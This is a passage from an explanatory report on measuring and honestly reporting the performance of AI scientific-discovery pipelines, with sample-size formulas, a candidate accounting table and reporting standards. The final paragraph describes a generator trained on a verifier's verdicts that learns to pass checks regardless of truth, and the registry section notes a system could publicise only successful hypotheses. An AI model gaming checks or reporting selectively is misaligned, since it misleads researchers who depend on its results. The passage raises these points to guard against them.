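Researchers can sometimes compare methods on candidates they have already tested. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* did this with 1,293 molecules tested against the enzyme AmpC, of which 247 were inhibitors. An established docking program scored an inhibitor better than an inactive molecule 76.5% of the time. The newer AI models Boltz-2 and AlphaFold 3 did so 68.1% and 60.5% of the time. But docking had picked the molecules, so this comparison doesn't show what the newer models would have found in the whole library.

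New experiments need large samples to separate two hit rates. With the conventional 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the approximate number of tests for each method is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two hit rates. For rates of 10% and 20%, this gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 196 tests per method. For rates of 10% and 15%, it gives about 683.

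Many published comparisons are far smaller. *CACHE Challenge #1* reports that one team's docking had a hit rate of about 3.4%, while a second method, which looks for molecules with a particular arrangement of chemical features, had no hits in 24 tests. The team calculated that a method as good as docking would also get no hits in 24 tests about 45% of the time, and rightly concluded that it couldn't tell which method was better.

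The laboratory should test candidates from all the methods together, without knowing which method chose each one. Otherwise a difference between batches, or extra effort on the favoured candidates, could look like better selection.

### What an honest report contains

A report should account for every candidate, including untested ones. The table does this for the running example, assuming the final experiment makes no errors.

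| Item | Count |
|---|---|
| Candidates generated | 10,000 |
| Rejected at stage one | 9,415 |
| Rejected at stage two | 479 |
| Tested in a final experiment | 106 |
| Confirmed | 81 |
| Rejected candidates audited | 300, none true |
| Withdrawn after publication | 0 so far, with the date of the last update |
| Screening cost | $68,500 |
| Expert time | About 850 hours |

The published counts from the Aletheia run are a good example for other reports because they show what happened at each check. The A-Lab correction shows why a report should also include a line for claims that its authors later withdraw.

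Choosing the problems at random is another way to avoid reporting only successes. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, gave OpenAI models 200 conjectures sampled from recent mathematics papers. In up to three passes, the models proposed proofs or counterexamples for 125 of them: 82 in the first, 26 in the second and 17 in the third. The median cost per attempt ranged from $0.41 to $1.71 across passes. Fresh instances of the same models approved 84% of the proposals, but no expert verified them. In the table above, the "Confirmed" line for this study would be "not measured", which is more informative than leaving the line out.

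The report should also give the exact prompts, thresholds, model versions and dates. Litvak notes that providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the name alone may not identify what the researchers tested.

### Proposed standards and registries

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would make such reports more consistent. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template for researchers to record how many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped their final hypotheses. It argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because researchers can easily run many experiments and report only the best results.

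*CONFIRM* (2026) sets reporting standards for AI agents that analyse brain scans. Researchers choose one of three standards before they see the results. The most lenient is for screening many claims, and the strictest requires a claim to pass five checks. The system records the outcome of each check, so readers can see why it withheld a claim and apply a stricter standard without repeating the analysis.

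Bisht and colleagues propose a central registry where AI systems would have to file each hypothesis before any simulation or automated laboratory test. Software could do this automatically, and the registry would preserve the failures that journals seldom publish. They acknowledge that it would be difficult to get researchers to agree on a registry and use it. Automatic filing would also make it easy for a system to register thousands of hypotheses, including contradictory ones, and publicise only those that succeeded. The registry would therefore have to show each system's failures and untested hypotheses alongside its successes.

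Some researchers already adapt standards from medicine. *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (2026) follows SQUIRE 2.0, a guideline for reporting quality improvement projects, and TRIPOD-LLM, which covers language models in health care. Preregistration was less established in AI research. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI venues did not require it as of October 2025.

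### When to measure again

A pipeline's error rates apply only to the setup that produced them. In Zubeldia and colleagues' experiment, three leading models given the same one-sentence prompt differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of planted errors they caught. Replacing that prompt with detailed instructions raised one AI agent's detection rate by 32 points in astrophysics and 39 in machine learning. Detection also varied by field. With the detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 18% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 58% in machine learning, possibly because it knew the machine-learning literature better.

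The builder should therefore repeat the seeded test after any change of model, prompt or field. Detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80% takes about 196 true seeds before the change and 196 after it, by the same calculation as for hit rates of 10% and 20%. Adding a few seeds to every batch can also reveal a provider's unannounced changes, though detecting a small one may take many batches.

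A new cutoff needs new measurements, even if the builder chose it based on an audit. Suppose an auditor finds five true claims just below the cutoff and the builder lowers it to include them. Those five now pass by design, so they are little help in estimating how many other true claims the new cutoff will miss. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees require a fresh sample whenever someone has used earlier results to redesign the filter.

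Training the generator on the verifier's verdicts makes the old measurements particularly unreliable, because the generator learns to produce candidates that pass, whether or not they are true. Suppose this training doubles the base rate in the running example from 1% to 2% but raises stage one's false positive rate from 5% to 25%. The share of candidates that pass stage one would rise from about 6% to 26%, which might look like progress, but precision would fall from 15% to 7%. The old false seeds would not reveal the problem. They came from the untrained generator, so they would still pass only 5% of the time. The builder needs new false seeds from the trained generator and should judge that generator's output with a test that was not used in training.
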